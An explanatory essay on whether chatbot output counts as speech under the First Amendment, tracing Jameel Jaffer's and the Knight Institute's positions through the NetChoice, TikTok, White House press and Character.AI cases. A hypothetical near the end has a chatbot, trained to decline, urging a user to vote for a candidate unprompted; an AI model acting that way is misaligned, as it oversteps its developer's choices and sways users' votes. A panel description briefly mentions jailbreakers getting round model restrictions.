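# Jameel Jaffer on whether generative AI outputs are speech under the First Amendment

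## What Jaffer has said about AI and free speech

Jameel Jaffer is a civil liberties lawyer and the first executive director of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The Institute brings lawsuits over free speech and press freedom, with a focus on digital technology, and commissions academic research on the same subjects. According to his official biography, the Institute's *Jameel Jaffer*, he launched it in 2016 after working at the American Civil Liberties Union. There he led or helped lead the teams that forced the Bush administration to release its "torture memos" and the Obama administration to release its "drone memos".

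Jaffer is not known to have said outright whether generative AI output counts as speech under the First Amendment, a question American courts have yet to settle. His known remarks on AI, most of them from a single day in February 2024, address the broader subject of how the technology affects public debate.

### The legal question

The First Amendment restrains government, not companies, so a developer (the company that trains a model and offers it to the public) may stop its chatbot from discussing abortion without raising a constitutional problem. A state that ordered the developer to do so would have to defend the order in court.

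Lawyers split such a dispute into two questions, which much of the public argument conflates. Coverage is the question of whether the First Amendment applies at all. It doesn't apply to a price-fixing agreement between two companies, for example, even though they make the agreement entirely in words. Protection is the question of whether a particular law survives when the First Amendment does apply. The First Amendment covers newspapers, but a newspaper can still lose a libel suit. A ruling that chatbot output is speech would therefore settle only coverage.

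First Amendment protection depends heavily on what a law targets. A content-based law singles out speech for its subject or message, such as a ban on chatbots giving advice about elections. Courts apply strict scrutiny to these laws, so the government must show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it, and most laws fail. A content-neutral law applies regardless of the message, such as a rule that every chatbot pause after two hours of continuous use. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to these laws, so the government needs an important interest and must not burden much more speech than necessary. The free speech group FIRE argues that state laws against political deepfakes are content-based and so must pass the stricter test. It also accepts that the First Amendment does not protect fraud, including scams that use the same technology.

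All this assumes that someone has rights, and a language model has none of its own. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), writing in the Washington University Law Review, describes a growing body of work by scholars who argue that AI outputs are so much like speech that they must be someone's, and that the only question left is whose.

One possible speaker is the developer, which selects the training data, tunes the model's behaviour and writes the standing instructions. These choices somewhat resemble an editor's. At a Capitol Hill briefing in September 2026, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center agreed that some of what developers do in building chatbots is expressive, but she rejected any all-or-nothing answer (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026). Nobody at the company chose the particular sentence a user reads, or has even seen it, so it is difficult to call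 the developer its speaker.

The user could also be considered the speaker. A novelist who directs a model through twenty drafts of a satire has a good claim to the result, much better than that of someone who types a factual question and reads the reply.

The remaining possibility relies on listener rights, the constitutional interest that readers, viewers and users have in receiving information and ideas. On this approach, it hardly matters who, if anyone, is speaking through the chatbot. For example, an American can assert a right to read a foreign author's pamphlet even if the author, living abroad, has no First Amendment rights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, relies on all of these interests together, arguing that output can reflect the expressive choices of creators and users and that it also involves users' right to receive information.

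The interest a court accepts matters in practice. A state law forbidding chatbots to criticise the governor would harm the developer as an editor, the user as an author and the reader as a reader. EFF mainly warns about laws of this kind. But if a state required developers to publish a summary of their training data, a developer with a speaker's rights could object that the state was forcing it to speak, while a reader with an interest in receiving information would lose nothing and might well gain.

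There are also intermediate positions. Salib argues that AI outputs receive only the weaker First Amendment protection that applies when government burdens speech indirectly, by regulating listening or tools such as loudspeakers. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, reaches nearly the opposite result and treats many chatbot outputs as protected speech. No decisive precedent supports either view. Lyons recounts that the first court to face the question, in the Character.AI litigation of 2025, said it was "not prepared" to call a model's output speech at that stage, and the case then settled. Other courts will have many chances to address the question. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?* cites a tracker with nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers.

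### The February 2024 symposium

On February 20, 2024, the Institute and Columbia's engineering school held a one-day symposium on generative AI, free speech and public discourse. Jaffer opened and closed the day with the engineering dean, Shih-Fu Chang. The schedule in Columbia Engineering's *Symposium* (2024) also lists an onstage conversation between Jaffer and the security technologist Bruce Schneier.

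Jaffer and Chang also signed a welcome note in the printed programme, Columbia Engineering's *Generative AI, Free Speech, & Public Discourse* (2024). They wrote that democracy depends on public discourse, "the messy process of discussion and contestation" through which people determine how they will be governed. They said this used to be "an entirely human activity, but now machines are in the conversation, too."

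That last phrase comes closer to claiming that machines speak than anything else in a text with Jaffer's name on it. It would be a stretch to read it as a legal claim, partly because the note was written jointly and to welcome an audience. Chang and Jaffer also go straight on to the algorithms that already influence discourse on social media. A ranking algorithm can greatly change a conversation without contributing a sentence to it, and being "in the conversation" may mean only that. They ask what legal and ethical frameworks society must put in place so that the technology strengthens democracy. The question implies that some regulation is legitimate, but leaves open which kinds, and whether any of them could reach the content of a chatbot's answers.

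In his introductory remarks, Jaffer defined public discourse as the speaking and listening that people do in the course of governing themselves democratically, according to Bernard's (2024) paraphrase in *Generative AI, Free Speech, & Public Discourse*. The idea that speaking and listening matter for what they contribute to self-government has a long history in First Amendment theory. Its best-known exponent is the philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn, who argued in the 1940s that free speech exists above all so that citizens can hear what they need in order to govern themselves.

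The definition easily covers some uses of chatbots. A voter who asks a model to explain a ballot measure is listening for a purpose close to the centre of self-government, whether or not anyone is speaking. A teenager's romantic role-play with a companion chatbot is much harder to fit in. But Jaffer was setting the subject of a symposium, not marking the limits of the First Amendment, which also covers video games and abstract painting. Bernard found surprisingly little discussion of public discourse in Jaffer's sense even at the symposium, where most speakers talked about online speech in general.

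In his longest published quotation from the event, Jaffer said, "We focus on the ways in which new technologies are reshaping democracy," and he added that lawyers and legal scholars could not answer such questions alone (Fan, 2024, *Navigating Generative AI and its Impact on the Future of Public Discourse*). He made the same point to Schneier, and the two discussed how to make interdisciplinary work succeed by gathering people early, taking everyone seriously, and building a vocabulary that lawyers and engineers can share. According to Bernard, Jaffer recalled that policymakers give some proposals far more credit when those proposals come from several disciplines.

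In the keynote just before, Schneier argued that chatbots may seem as trustworthy as a friend while serving the profits of the corporations that run them. He wanted government safety rules like those for airlines, a dedicated agency for AI and robotics, and publicly built models under political accountability. A public model would add to the available chatbots without restricting anyone's speech, whereas an agency with power over what private chatbots may tell people would quickly run into strict scrutiny. Neither Bernard nor Fan reports Jaffer's view on this point, but their short articles cover a full day, so the omission is only weak evidence that he had nothing to say about it. Sharing a stage with Schneier also doesn't mean that Jaffer endorsed his proposals.

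Jaffer was not on the symposium's First Amendment panel. His colleague Katy Glenn Bass moderated it, and another colleague, Nadine Farid Johnson, was a panellist. The suggestions Bernard collected from the whole day included transparency about training data and special access to models for researchers and journalists, but he attributes neither to Jaffer.

### April 2025 and afterwards

The Institute returned to the subject in a larger project, led by its senior AI adviser, the philosopher Seth Lazar, on how advanced AI might harm or strengthen democratic freedoms. The project culminated in a symposium on April 10 and 11, 2025. The Institute posted a video of the opening remarks, but no printed remark by Jaffer from either day has been found.

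One panel at the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms* (2025) was about alignment techniques, the training methods that shape what a model will and will not say. The organisers wrote in the event's description that companies use these techniques partly to avoid liability and embarrassment, and that this affects "the expressive interests of model users (including jailbreakers)". Jailbreakers are people who word their requests to get around a model's restrictions. The panel was to consider how to preserve expressive interests against both private and state control.

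In this description, the user holds the interest in free expression, and the developer appears mainly as a threat to it. A lawyer defending a chatbot company would instead call the same restrictions the company's own editorial choices. The description is limited evidence of Jaffer's views on the First Amendment question. He did not sign it, and an "expressive interest" is not the same as a First Amendment right, since the First Amendment gives a user no claim against a private company's filters. The speech question was also a small part of the programme. The organisers introduced another panel by asserting that language models would have their largest effects through the software agents they power, not the content they generate.

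The Character.AI ruling a month later, in May 2025, was a natural occasion for Jaffer to comment directly on chatbot output, but no comment by him on the ruling has surfaced. The Knight First Amendment Institute did go to court over generative AI, filing an amicus brief (a brief from a non-party that advises the court) that defended California's training data law against the developer xAI. The Institute's announcement, *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, quoted a legal fellow, Stephany Kim, and listed four of the Institute's lawyers, not including Jaffer.

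### Why his positions in other disputes matter

This leaves his views on related questions, which are useful evidence because Jaffer or the Institute has already entered a comparable dispute for each possible answer to whose speech an output is. If the output is the developer's speech, that is presumably because training and tuning a model resemble the choices of a newspaper editor or a social media platform, and the NetChoice cases concerned when a platform's choices count as its own expression. If protection depends mainly on the user's right to receive information, the closest comparisons are the TikTok ban and the dispute over White House reporters' access. The xAI case tests how far a developer's speech rights would protect it against a law that only requires disclosure.

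These sources are not equally good evidence of Jaffer's views. The Knight First Amendment Institute names the lawyers on its filings, so readers can tell which briefs he signed. He is among the counsel in the White House case, filed in October 2026, and in the Institute's announcement of it he said that "democracy requires an informed public". He said something similar about listening and self-government in 2024, which is some reason to think this is his settled view. A brief without his name shows what the organisation he runs was willing to argue, and he probably agreed with it, though that is an inference. Even a brief he signed is advocacy, written to win a particular case on the available precedents.

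It is also unclear how far Jaffer would trust the analogies. *Reimagining the First Amendment in the Digital Age*, an undated article published by Arnold Ventures, a funder of the Institute, notes that newspaper publishers fought the landmark press cases of the 1960s and 1970s. "Many things have changed since then," Jaffer says there, and the first change he names is technology. He was talking about the whole field, not about AI, but someone who thinks the old cases fit social media imperfectly might well think the same of chatbots. His emphasis on self-government supports protecting what citizens can learn from a chatbot, but it could equally support regulating chatbots that flood public debate with falsehoods, a danger he and Chang mentioned in their welcome note.

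## Whose speech it is: the NetChoice cases on social media

### The Florida and Texas laws

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting what the largest social media companies could do with their users' posts. Florida barred platforms from banning candidates for office, using algorithms to promote or bury posts by or about them, or censoring a "journalistic enterprise" because of what it published. Texas went further and barred platforms from censoring any user's expression because of its viewpoint. It defined "censor" to include demoting a post as well as deleting it. Texas's lawyer told the Supreme Court that a platform could remove every post about Al-Qaeda, but could not remove only the favourable ones. Both laws also required platforms to explain removals to the affected users.

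NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws together with a second industry group. The states replied that moderating posts is conduct, not speech, so the First Amendment did not apply. The companies argued that moderation is editorial judgment, meaning a publisher's or platform's choice of what to carry, exclude or rank. Courts can treat that choice as the publisher's or platform's own expression. The companies said any law affecting it is either subject to strict scrutiny or automatically invalid. On appeal, the Eleventh Circuit kept most of Florida's law on hold, while the Fifth Circuit sided with Texas and held that moderation was "not speech".

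### Jaffer's position between the two sides

Jaffer thought the laws were unconstitutional but that the companies' main arguments were wrong. He signed the brief that the Knight First Amendment Institute (2021) filed in the Eleventh Circuit in support of the platforms. He and his colleague Scott Wilkens then wrote a New York Times essay, *Social Media Companies Want to Co-opt the First Amendment* (2021), that called the laws "payback" for decisions such as removing Donald Trump's accounts. They also warned that the companies' theory would block sensible laws on privacy and transparency. Jaffer also signed the brief that the Knight First Amendment Institute (2023) filed when the cases reached the Supreme Court. That brief supported neither party, though the argument had changed less than the Institute's formal position.

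Jaffer first addresses whether the First Amendment covers what social media companies do. "There's no question in my mind that social media companies exercise editorial judgment," he said at a Harvard debate in September 2023 (transcript in Hendrix, 2023, *Experts Debate Social Media and the First Amendment*). He said platforms constantly judge the relative value of different kinds of speech, much as newspapers do in choosing articles and parade organisers do in choosing floats. Both comparisons come from Supreme Court cases. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Hurley* (1995), it let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay rights group.

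In its Supreme Court brief, the Institute said that platforms exercise editorial judgment when they set and enforce community standards and when they attach warning labels to posts. It did not extend this claim to everything else they do. It argued that a court should ask whether a company exercises editorial judgment in the specific activity that a law regulates. Its example was a 1937 case in which the Court upheld an order requiring the Associated Press to rehire an editor it had fired for union activity. The order left the AP free to publish whatever it liked.

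Jaffer said at Harvard that the presence of editorial judgment "isn't the end of the analysis", because a court must still decide whether the public has a strong enough reason to override it. The Institute relied here on the *Turner* cases of the 1990s, which concerned a federal rule requiring cable operators to carry local broadcast stations. The Court agreed that the rule burdened the operators' editorial judgment. But because the rule did not depend on anyone's message, the Court applied only intermediate scrutiny and upheld it. The Institute thought the Florida and Texas laws failed even that test.

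Jaffer also gave an example of a rule that might survive First Amendment review. It would let a large platform take down candidates' posts in the last weeks before an election only under published rules that it applied to everyone. He thought the public's interest in hearing from candidates might then outweigh Facebook's or TikTok's interest in promoting its favourites. He added that he was not defending Florida's law, which he regarded as retaliation.

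The third part of the argument matters most for AI. The essay had said that the First Amendment should apply differently to social media companies than to newspapers. When Patel (2021), in *Can we regulate social media without breaking the First Amendment?*, asked him how to distinguish the two, Jaffer said he regretted the phrasing. He said he meant that courts should look at how a company exercises editorial discretion, not at what kind of company it is. The Times's editors had traded drafts with him and Wilkens several times, queried individual words, and chosen the title and placement. Platforms instead exercise their judgment through community standards, which they implement "both through human decision-makers and also through algorithmic ones". He readily agreed that the Times's own comment section works more like Facebook.

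The same rule can therefore burden one editor heavily and another hardly at all. Jaffer thought it would be ridiculous for Congress to make the Times explain why it had rejected an op-ed and hear an appeal. He did not think the same about requiring this of a platform that removes a user's post, partly because some platforms already explain removals voluntarily.

Noah Feldman, the Harvard law professor who moderated the debate, found this middle position unstable. He thought that either platforms have the same rights as newspapers, or the government may hold them to the free speech rules that bind it. He also worried about letting the Supreme Court decide which regulations were reasonable. Jaffer replied that the law already makes such distinctions, since cities license parades but nobody would accept licences for newspapers. This is a good answer to the charge that he was proposing something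 new, but it does less to address Feldman's worry about the Court.

The other speaker, Daphne Keller of Stanford, agreed that platforms have First Amendment rights but wanted to reduce their power rather than have government direct how they use it. Under her approach, users could choose among competing filters built on top of a platform, such as one run by their church. She argued that when technology lets government reach its goal by giving individuals more control, courts should prefer that to a top-down rule. Her argument could be a serious problem for Jaffer's election rule, at least if a court applied strict scrutiny because the rule singles out political candidates.

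### Moody v. NetChoice and Justice Barrett's question

The Supreme Court decided the two cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). All nine justices agreed to set aside both appeals court rulings because neither court had examined the full range of services the laws might cover. The Court did not decide whether either law was constitutional.

Justice Elena Kagan nonetheless corrected the Fifth Circuit in her opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court (2024). She explained that platforms make protected expressive choices when they apply their content standards to feeds such as Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Texas could not interfere with those choices merely to obtain a better balance of views, and its law would fail even intermediate scrutiny.

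In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Comments on Supreme Court Ruling*, Jaffer called the decision "careful and considered". He said it properly recognised platforms as "editors" while rejecting the claim that all regulation of them is unconstitutional. His summary is fair, though Kagan left less room for regulation than Jaffer had asked for. The Institute had emphasised that platforms publish nearly everything users submit, and that users don't attribute the posts to the platform's owners. Kagan wrote that neither fact removes a platform's protection. A state defending Jaffer's election rule would now also have to show that it wasn't trying to rebalance debate. It might succeed, since the rule requires consistent procedures rather than a particular mix of speech, but the argument looks harder than it did in 2023.

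Kagan set aside feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, with no content standards of the platform's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett took up the issue in a separate opinion. Suppose people at a platform decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find and delete them. Barrett thought the First Amendment protects the deletions, even if no person sees most of them, because the algorithm carries out a human choice. She asked, but did not decide, whether any human has made an expressive choice if the owners "hand the reins to an AI tool", telling it to remove hateful content and leaving a large language model to work out what is hateful.

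Her doubt matters because Kagan's discussion of the feeds had only five votes, including Barrett's. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, raised a similar doubt. He observed that even the people who build AI systems often cannot explain the systems' decisions, and asked whether those decisions are as expressive as human ones. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cited the Institute's brief when she urged courts to examine how each regulated activity works before deciding whether it is expression.

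Lawyers disagree about how much *Moody* settled. According to EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, the only unquestionably expressive activity is removing or demoting posts that break a platform's own guidelines. The law professor Eugene Volokh, at The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), thinks the Court rightly gave platforms the same broad power over curated feeds that newspapers have over their pages. But he notes that Barrett's questions may leave some kinds of curation without full protection.

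### From platforms to AI developers

A platform chooses among posts that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot composes new text. The developer makes most of its choices before the chatbot writes anything, when it trains the model, writes the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and decides what the model should refuse to discuss. Calling the output the developer's speech means claiming that these choices carry through to the sentences a user reads.

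In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson are inclined to protect AI output, partly because of the rights of the companies that create the models. They put more weight on users' rights to speak with a model's help and to receive what it produces.

FIRE (2026), EFF, the Cato Institute and two other groups made a much stronger claim for the developer in a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk. The groups argue that Anthropic's employees express their values in Claude's design. The employees choose its training data, train it to revise its answers against written principles that the company calls a constitution, and train it to always refuse certain requests.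 Because changing these directions changes the outputs, the groups argue that forcing Claude to answer differently would force Anthropic to say something it does not believe.

This is convincing for refusals, which reflect a decision people at the company made about a known kind of content, but less convincing for everything else Claude writes. A school that changes its curriculum will change what its pupils write, but that doesn't make their essays the school's speech. Part of the dispute also concerned uses such as selecting targets for missiles, which are hard to describe as expression.

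Anthropic won in a federal trial court in August 2026. As Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished the company for criticising it. Her reasoning protects what Anthropic's executives said in public, and it would hold even if none of Claude's output were Anthropic's speech. The ruling did not end the dispute, because Anthropic had also filed a narrower case in the federal appeals court in Washington.

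Salib denies that anyone with First Amendment rights communicates through a chatbot's output. A user who asks a question is no more the author of the answer than if she had asked a person. Developers build these systems to produce almost any idea, including many that nobody at the company has thought of or would endorse, so an output no more expresses the developer's views than a child's remarks express her parents'. David Atkinson and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025), arguing that speech requires an intention to communicate, which a model lacks.

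*Moody* offers a partial reply to Salib. Kagan repeated the holding in *Hurley* that parade organisers keep their rights even if they admit almost everyone and have no particular message, so a developer does not need one either. Still, parade organisers know which groups are marching. Barrett's deletion algorithm has no intent of its own, but she would protect its work because the people who wrote the rule had intent. This reasoning covers only what the rule decides. A developer that trains a model to be helpful and honest has settled far less about any given answer than a platform that bans posts supporting one candidate, and has come closer to leaving the decision to the model.

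A 2026 post published by the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes sorting cases in roughly this way, using a test borrowed from the US Copyright Office. Courts would ask how much a human contributed to the expression and how predictably the output followed from that contribution. A journalist who has AI tighten her own draft would count as a speaker. An artist who works through hundreds of prompts would have a claim only to the selection and arrangement of the results. A campaign operative who releases a swarm of AI agents with a general goal would have no claim to their messages.

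The test tends to favour users over developers, because users are more likely to have shaped a particular text. A serious weakness is that mistakes would do much more harm than they do in copyright, where unprotected work is free for anyone to share, because the government could suppress work that the First Amendment doesn't cover. The Institute published the post, but that doesn't make it evidence of what Jaffer thinks.

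By Jaffer's own criteria, a chatbot is more like a newspaper than Facebook is in one respect and less like one in another. The Institute's brief treated warning labels as the platforms' own speech, noting that platforms generate them, unlike most of what they carry. A developer's system also generates the chatbot's answers. But nobody at the developer reads or edits an answer before it goes out, whereas the Times edited Jaffer's essay. In 2021 he said, about enforcing community standards, that platforms exercise judgment through algorithms. Extending that remark to a model that writes its own sentences might favour the developer, but he has not publicly done so.

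### A refusal and an unforeseen answer

Suppose a developer trains its chatbot not to recommend candidates, and the chatbot reliably declines in testing. A month before a mayoral election, a user asks it to compare two candidates' plans to deal with flooding. It compares the plans fairly, then urges her to vote for one candidate for a reason that appears in neither plan. Nobody at the company wanted or foresaw the recommendation, and the user didn't ask for it.

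A state law that required chatbots to recommend a candidate whenever a user asked would override the refusal, which is a choice that people made about a category of content and that the model carries out. The refusal closely resembles both the community standards that the Institute defended and the algorithm that Barrett would protect. Calling it editorial judgment would go only slightly further than what Jaffer has said. Under his approach, a court would still have to weigh the state's reasons, though it is hard to think of a good reason for forcing a company to endorse a politician.

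Under a law forbidding chatbots to recommend candidates in the month before an election, the state might penalise a developer whose chatbot recommended one in answer to a question about flooding. If the developer had tried to prevent such recommendations, it could hardly claim this one as its own message. The user would have no better claim to be the author, since she only asked about flooding. If anyone's rights protect the answer, they are probably her rights as a reader. But a developer that had deliberately trained its model to endorse candidates could object to the law as a speaker, and so could a user who had asked for help with a campaign speech. Their objections would be strong, because the law is content-based.

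The same sentence could thus be a company's speech in one case, a user's in another and nobody's in a third. Jaffer's method allows for this, since he told Patel that courts should draw these lines case by case, according to function. It is unknown whether he would accept that result for chatbots. He would probably resist any general government code for what chatbots may say. When Patel asked him about a speech code for platforms, he called it a bad idea and asked how President Trump would have defined vaccine misinformation.

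## What users have a right to receive: TikTok, the White House press corps and Character.AI

The user who asked about flooding may have a right to read the answer, even though she did not write it. The best-known Supreme Court decision on that right is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Under a 1962 law, the post office held back mail from abroad that officials considered communist propaganda, and delivered it only if the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, a publisher of pamphlets, sued after learning that the post office was holding his copy of the *Peking Review*, and the Court ruled for him unanimously. The justices thought the law burdened readers, even though it banned nothing, because many people would be afraid to tell the government in writing that they wanted such material.

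Justice William Brennan wrote in a separate opinion that if Lamont had relied on the publisher's rights, he would have had to show that the First Amendment protects propaganda written abroad for a foreign government. The Court could avoid that question because Lamont, an American, relied on his own right to receive his mail.

*Lamont* is hard to apply to a chatbot's answer because people in Beijing wrote the *Peking Review*, so the Court did not have to consider a text without an author.

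### The TikTok ban

In 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless ByteDance, its Chinese parent company, sold the app's American business by January 19, 2025. The government feared that China could collect data on Americans and covertly shape what they watched. Jaffer opposed the law from the beginning. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Comments on Challenge to Federal TikTok Ban* (2024), he compared it to repressive regimes' restrictions on foreign media.

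He was also the lead lawyer on the Institute's Supreme Court brief, which Free Press and PEN America joined. In *Brief of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Free Press*, Jaffer, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) concentrated on Americans' right to receive speech from abroad, largely leaving it to others to defend TikTok's rights and its users' right to post. They traced the right to receive information to *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943), in which the Court struck down a ban on door-to-door leafleting partly for the sake of householders who wanted the leaflets. They also recalled that in the 1950s, officials looking for communist propaganda detained copies of *Chess for Beginners* and held up *The Economist* on its way to American subscribers.

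Jaffer and colleagues acknowledged two cases that the listeners' side had lost. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Court accepted that Americans who wanted to meet a Belgian journalist had a First Amendment interest in doing so, but let the government keep him out because of Congress's power over immigration. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), it let the government require a "political propaganda" label on three films from a Canadian agency because the label did not stop anyone from seeing them. Listener rights therefore seem much more useful against bans than against labels, though another government power may override them even when the government imposes a ban.

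The passage most relevant to AI concerns TikTok's algorithm. Jaffer and his colleagues counted "ByteDance's input into TikTok's recommendation algorithm" as foreign speech that Americans had a right to receive. On this view, even a sale would harm users, who would lose the current owners' selection of videos. Jaffer has thus signed a brief claiming a right to receive an algorithm's work from a company that may have no First Amendment rights of its own because it is foreign. But he and his colleagues based this claim on the ground that the algorithm reflects the platform's editorial judgments. They assumed that people had made those judgments and did not consider what would follow if nobody had.

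The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and found that concern about data on 170 million Americans was enough to justify the law. According to the law firm Phelps Dunbar, the Court mentioned the right to receive information but did not rule on it. So *Lamont* is still good law, but it did not help TikTok's users.

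Jaffer said in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Supreme Court's TikTok Ruling Weakens Our Democracy, Knight Institute Says* that the justices had "weakened the First Amendment" and expanded the government's power to restrict speech in the name of national security. Less than a year later, he and Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, wrote in *The US supreme court's TikTok ruling is a scandal* that the Court's deference to the government had been "spectacularly misplaced" because its main effect was to give the American government enormous power over a platform's policies.

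Suppose Congress banned a Chinese company's chatbot because its answers about Taiwan followed Beijing's line. The argument in Jaffer's brief would apply fairly easily, because people in China would have chosen that line and trained the model to follow it. According to the brief, the government has no legitimate interest in keeping even foreign propaganda from Americans. Jaffer would very likely oppose the ban, though this is an inference. But Congress could avoid much of his argument by citing data collection instead. People tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, so the reasoning on which TikTok lost might apply even more strongly.

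### The White House press corps

After returning to office in 2025, President Trump removed the Associated Press from the White House press pool for refusing to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". He later barred CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House altogether. Jaffer objected on behalf of the audience as well as the press. In *Knight Institute To Support Banned News Organizations in Court* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026), he called the bans an attack on "the public's right to independent information about the government".

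The lawsuit he helped bring the next month, *Roth v. Trump*, relies on that right. The six plaintiffs are readers and listeners, not banned reporters. They include Kenneth Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, a historian, a high school civics teacher and a student journalist. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Roth v. Trump* summarises their two main claims, which are that the White House press spaces are a public forum and that the government may not exclude people from them because of their viewpoint. The plaintiffs want a court to end the policy for all White House reporters. In the institute's *Trump’s “Ban on the Free Press” Violates the First Amendment Rights*, Jaffer said that "an informed public requires an independent press".

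The news organisations had already won part of what they wanted on October 13, when Judge Timothy Kelly ordered the White House to stop barring CNN, MS NOW and Politico from its press facilities. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, he found that the government had retaliated against them for their reporting and discriminated based on viewpoint, but he did not address the press pool. His decision rests on the outlets' own rights, so it does not settle whether their readers can sue.

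Good precedent supports letting users sue. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), consumers challenged a state ban on advertising the prices of prescription drugs. No pharmacist was a plaintiff. The Court held that the consumers could sue because they had a right to receive the advertisements, and it struck down the ban.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) is a greater obstacle. Two states and five social media users had sued federal officials for pressing platforms to remove posts, mostly about Covid-19 and elections. The plaintiffs also claimed a right to listen to the people whose posts had disappeared. Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, called this theory "startlingly broad", since it would let any user sue over the censorship of anyone else she wanted to hear. She wrote that a listener can sue only if she has a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker". The plaintiffs were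 scientists, pundits and activists who needed open debate for their work, but that was not enough because they could not point to a particular removal that had harmed them.

The *Roth* plaintiffs also say they need the speech for their work. Their case looks stronger in other respects. The president openly announced his policy and applies it directly to named outlets, whereas the *Murthy* plaintiffs had to prove that officials' pressure, rather than the platforms' own rules, caused the removals. But CNN can still report on the president from outside the building, so the plaintiffs will have to show what they are missing. The Institute's public summaries of the case do not discuss *Murthy*. In November 2026 the two sides were still filing arguments on whether the court should block the policy while the case continues.

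Even if Jaffer's clients win, the case will offer little guidance on chatbots, because its speakers are easy to identify as reporters, who have full First Amendment rights and want to be heard. Jaffer might well take chatbot users' side, though, if Congress required every chatbot to write "Gulf of America". The harm to users would resemble the harm he sees in the AP's exclusion, which he described in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Excluding the AP From White House Briefings Is an Attack* as an attack on the public's right to "undistorted information about the government".

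### The Character.AI case

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida after the death of her 14-year-old son. He had spent months talking to chatbots that play fictional people on the company's app, Character.AI. She alleged that the app was defective and that the company had been negligent and deceptive. She also sued Google over its alleged part in developing the technology.

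The company asked the court to dismiss the case and relied heavily on listeners' rights. According to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, the company argued that a victory for Garcia would violate users' right to interact with its chatbots, partly because she wanted a court order changing how they worked. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case* quotes the company's further claim that listeners may receive speech "regardless of its source".

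That claim resembles the Supreme Court's reasoning in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), which let companies spend money on referendum campaigns. The Court said speech can inform the public equally well whether it comes from a corporation or an individual. Garcia's lawyers replied that speech needs a human who intends to communicate something, and that a language model predicting the next word has no intent. *Bellotti* does not resolve this objection, because the bank's executives knew what they wanted to tell voters.

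Judge Anne Conway ruled on May 21, 2025, that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that this was odd, because the company was not itself a listener, and if it was not claiming to be a publisher either, its First Amendment role was unclear. Conway also wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She let most of Garcia's claims proceed.

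Conway's two conclusions are consistent. Users have a right to receive speech, and the company may assert that right for them, but the right applies only if there is speech to receive. The company had hoped the listener argument would let it avoid the question of whose speech the output was. Conway treated the argument as raising a similar question, whether the output was speech at all.

The company asked for permission to appeal before the case ended. FIRE supported the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which described AI as a pervasive tool for communicating, finding information and creating knowledge. Conway refused. Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her earlier ruling.

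FIRE argued that the First Amendment must protect AI output just as it protects expression that people create with any other tool. That argument works well for a speechwriter who uses a chatbot to polish her draft, but less well for a companion character, which is less like a tool because it composes its own half of a conversation. EFF's objection to the ruling seems stronger because it also relies on users' interest in receiving the answers, which doesn't depend on the user being the author.

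Clay Calvert, who writes on media law, objected in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that, "perhaps surprisingly and certainly unfortunately", the ruling might mean that chatbots responding to people in words are not engaging in speech. He and FIRE can both point to a long line of cases in which courts dismissed negligence suits that blamed songs, films or games for a death. But each of those works had human authors, so the courts could assume that the works were speech, which is what Garcia's lawyers disputed about chatbot output.

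### Listening without a speaker

The Supreme Court came close to stating the problem in the 1976 drug price case. "Freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker," it said, and added that where a speaker exists, the First Amendment protects the recipients too. Read literally, that counts against any argument that relies on listener rights alone. But the justices were thinking of speakers who prefer to stay silent, and they had no reason at the time to consider text that nobody had composed.

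The case for extending the right to AI output starts with the reader. A voter who gets a clear explanation of a ballot measure learns the same thing whether a clerk or a model wrote it. The government's motive for suppressing the explanation may also be the same. A governor who bans chatbots from criticising him is trying to control what citizens think, and it would be strange to allow the ban because the criticism came from a machine.

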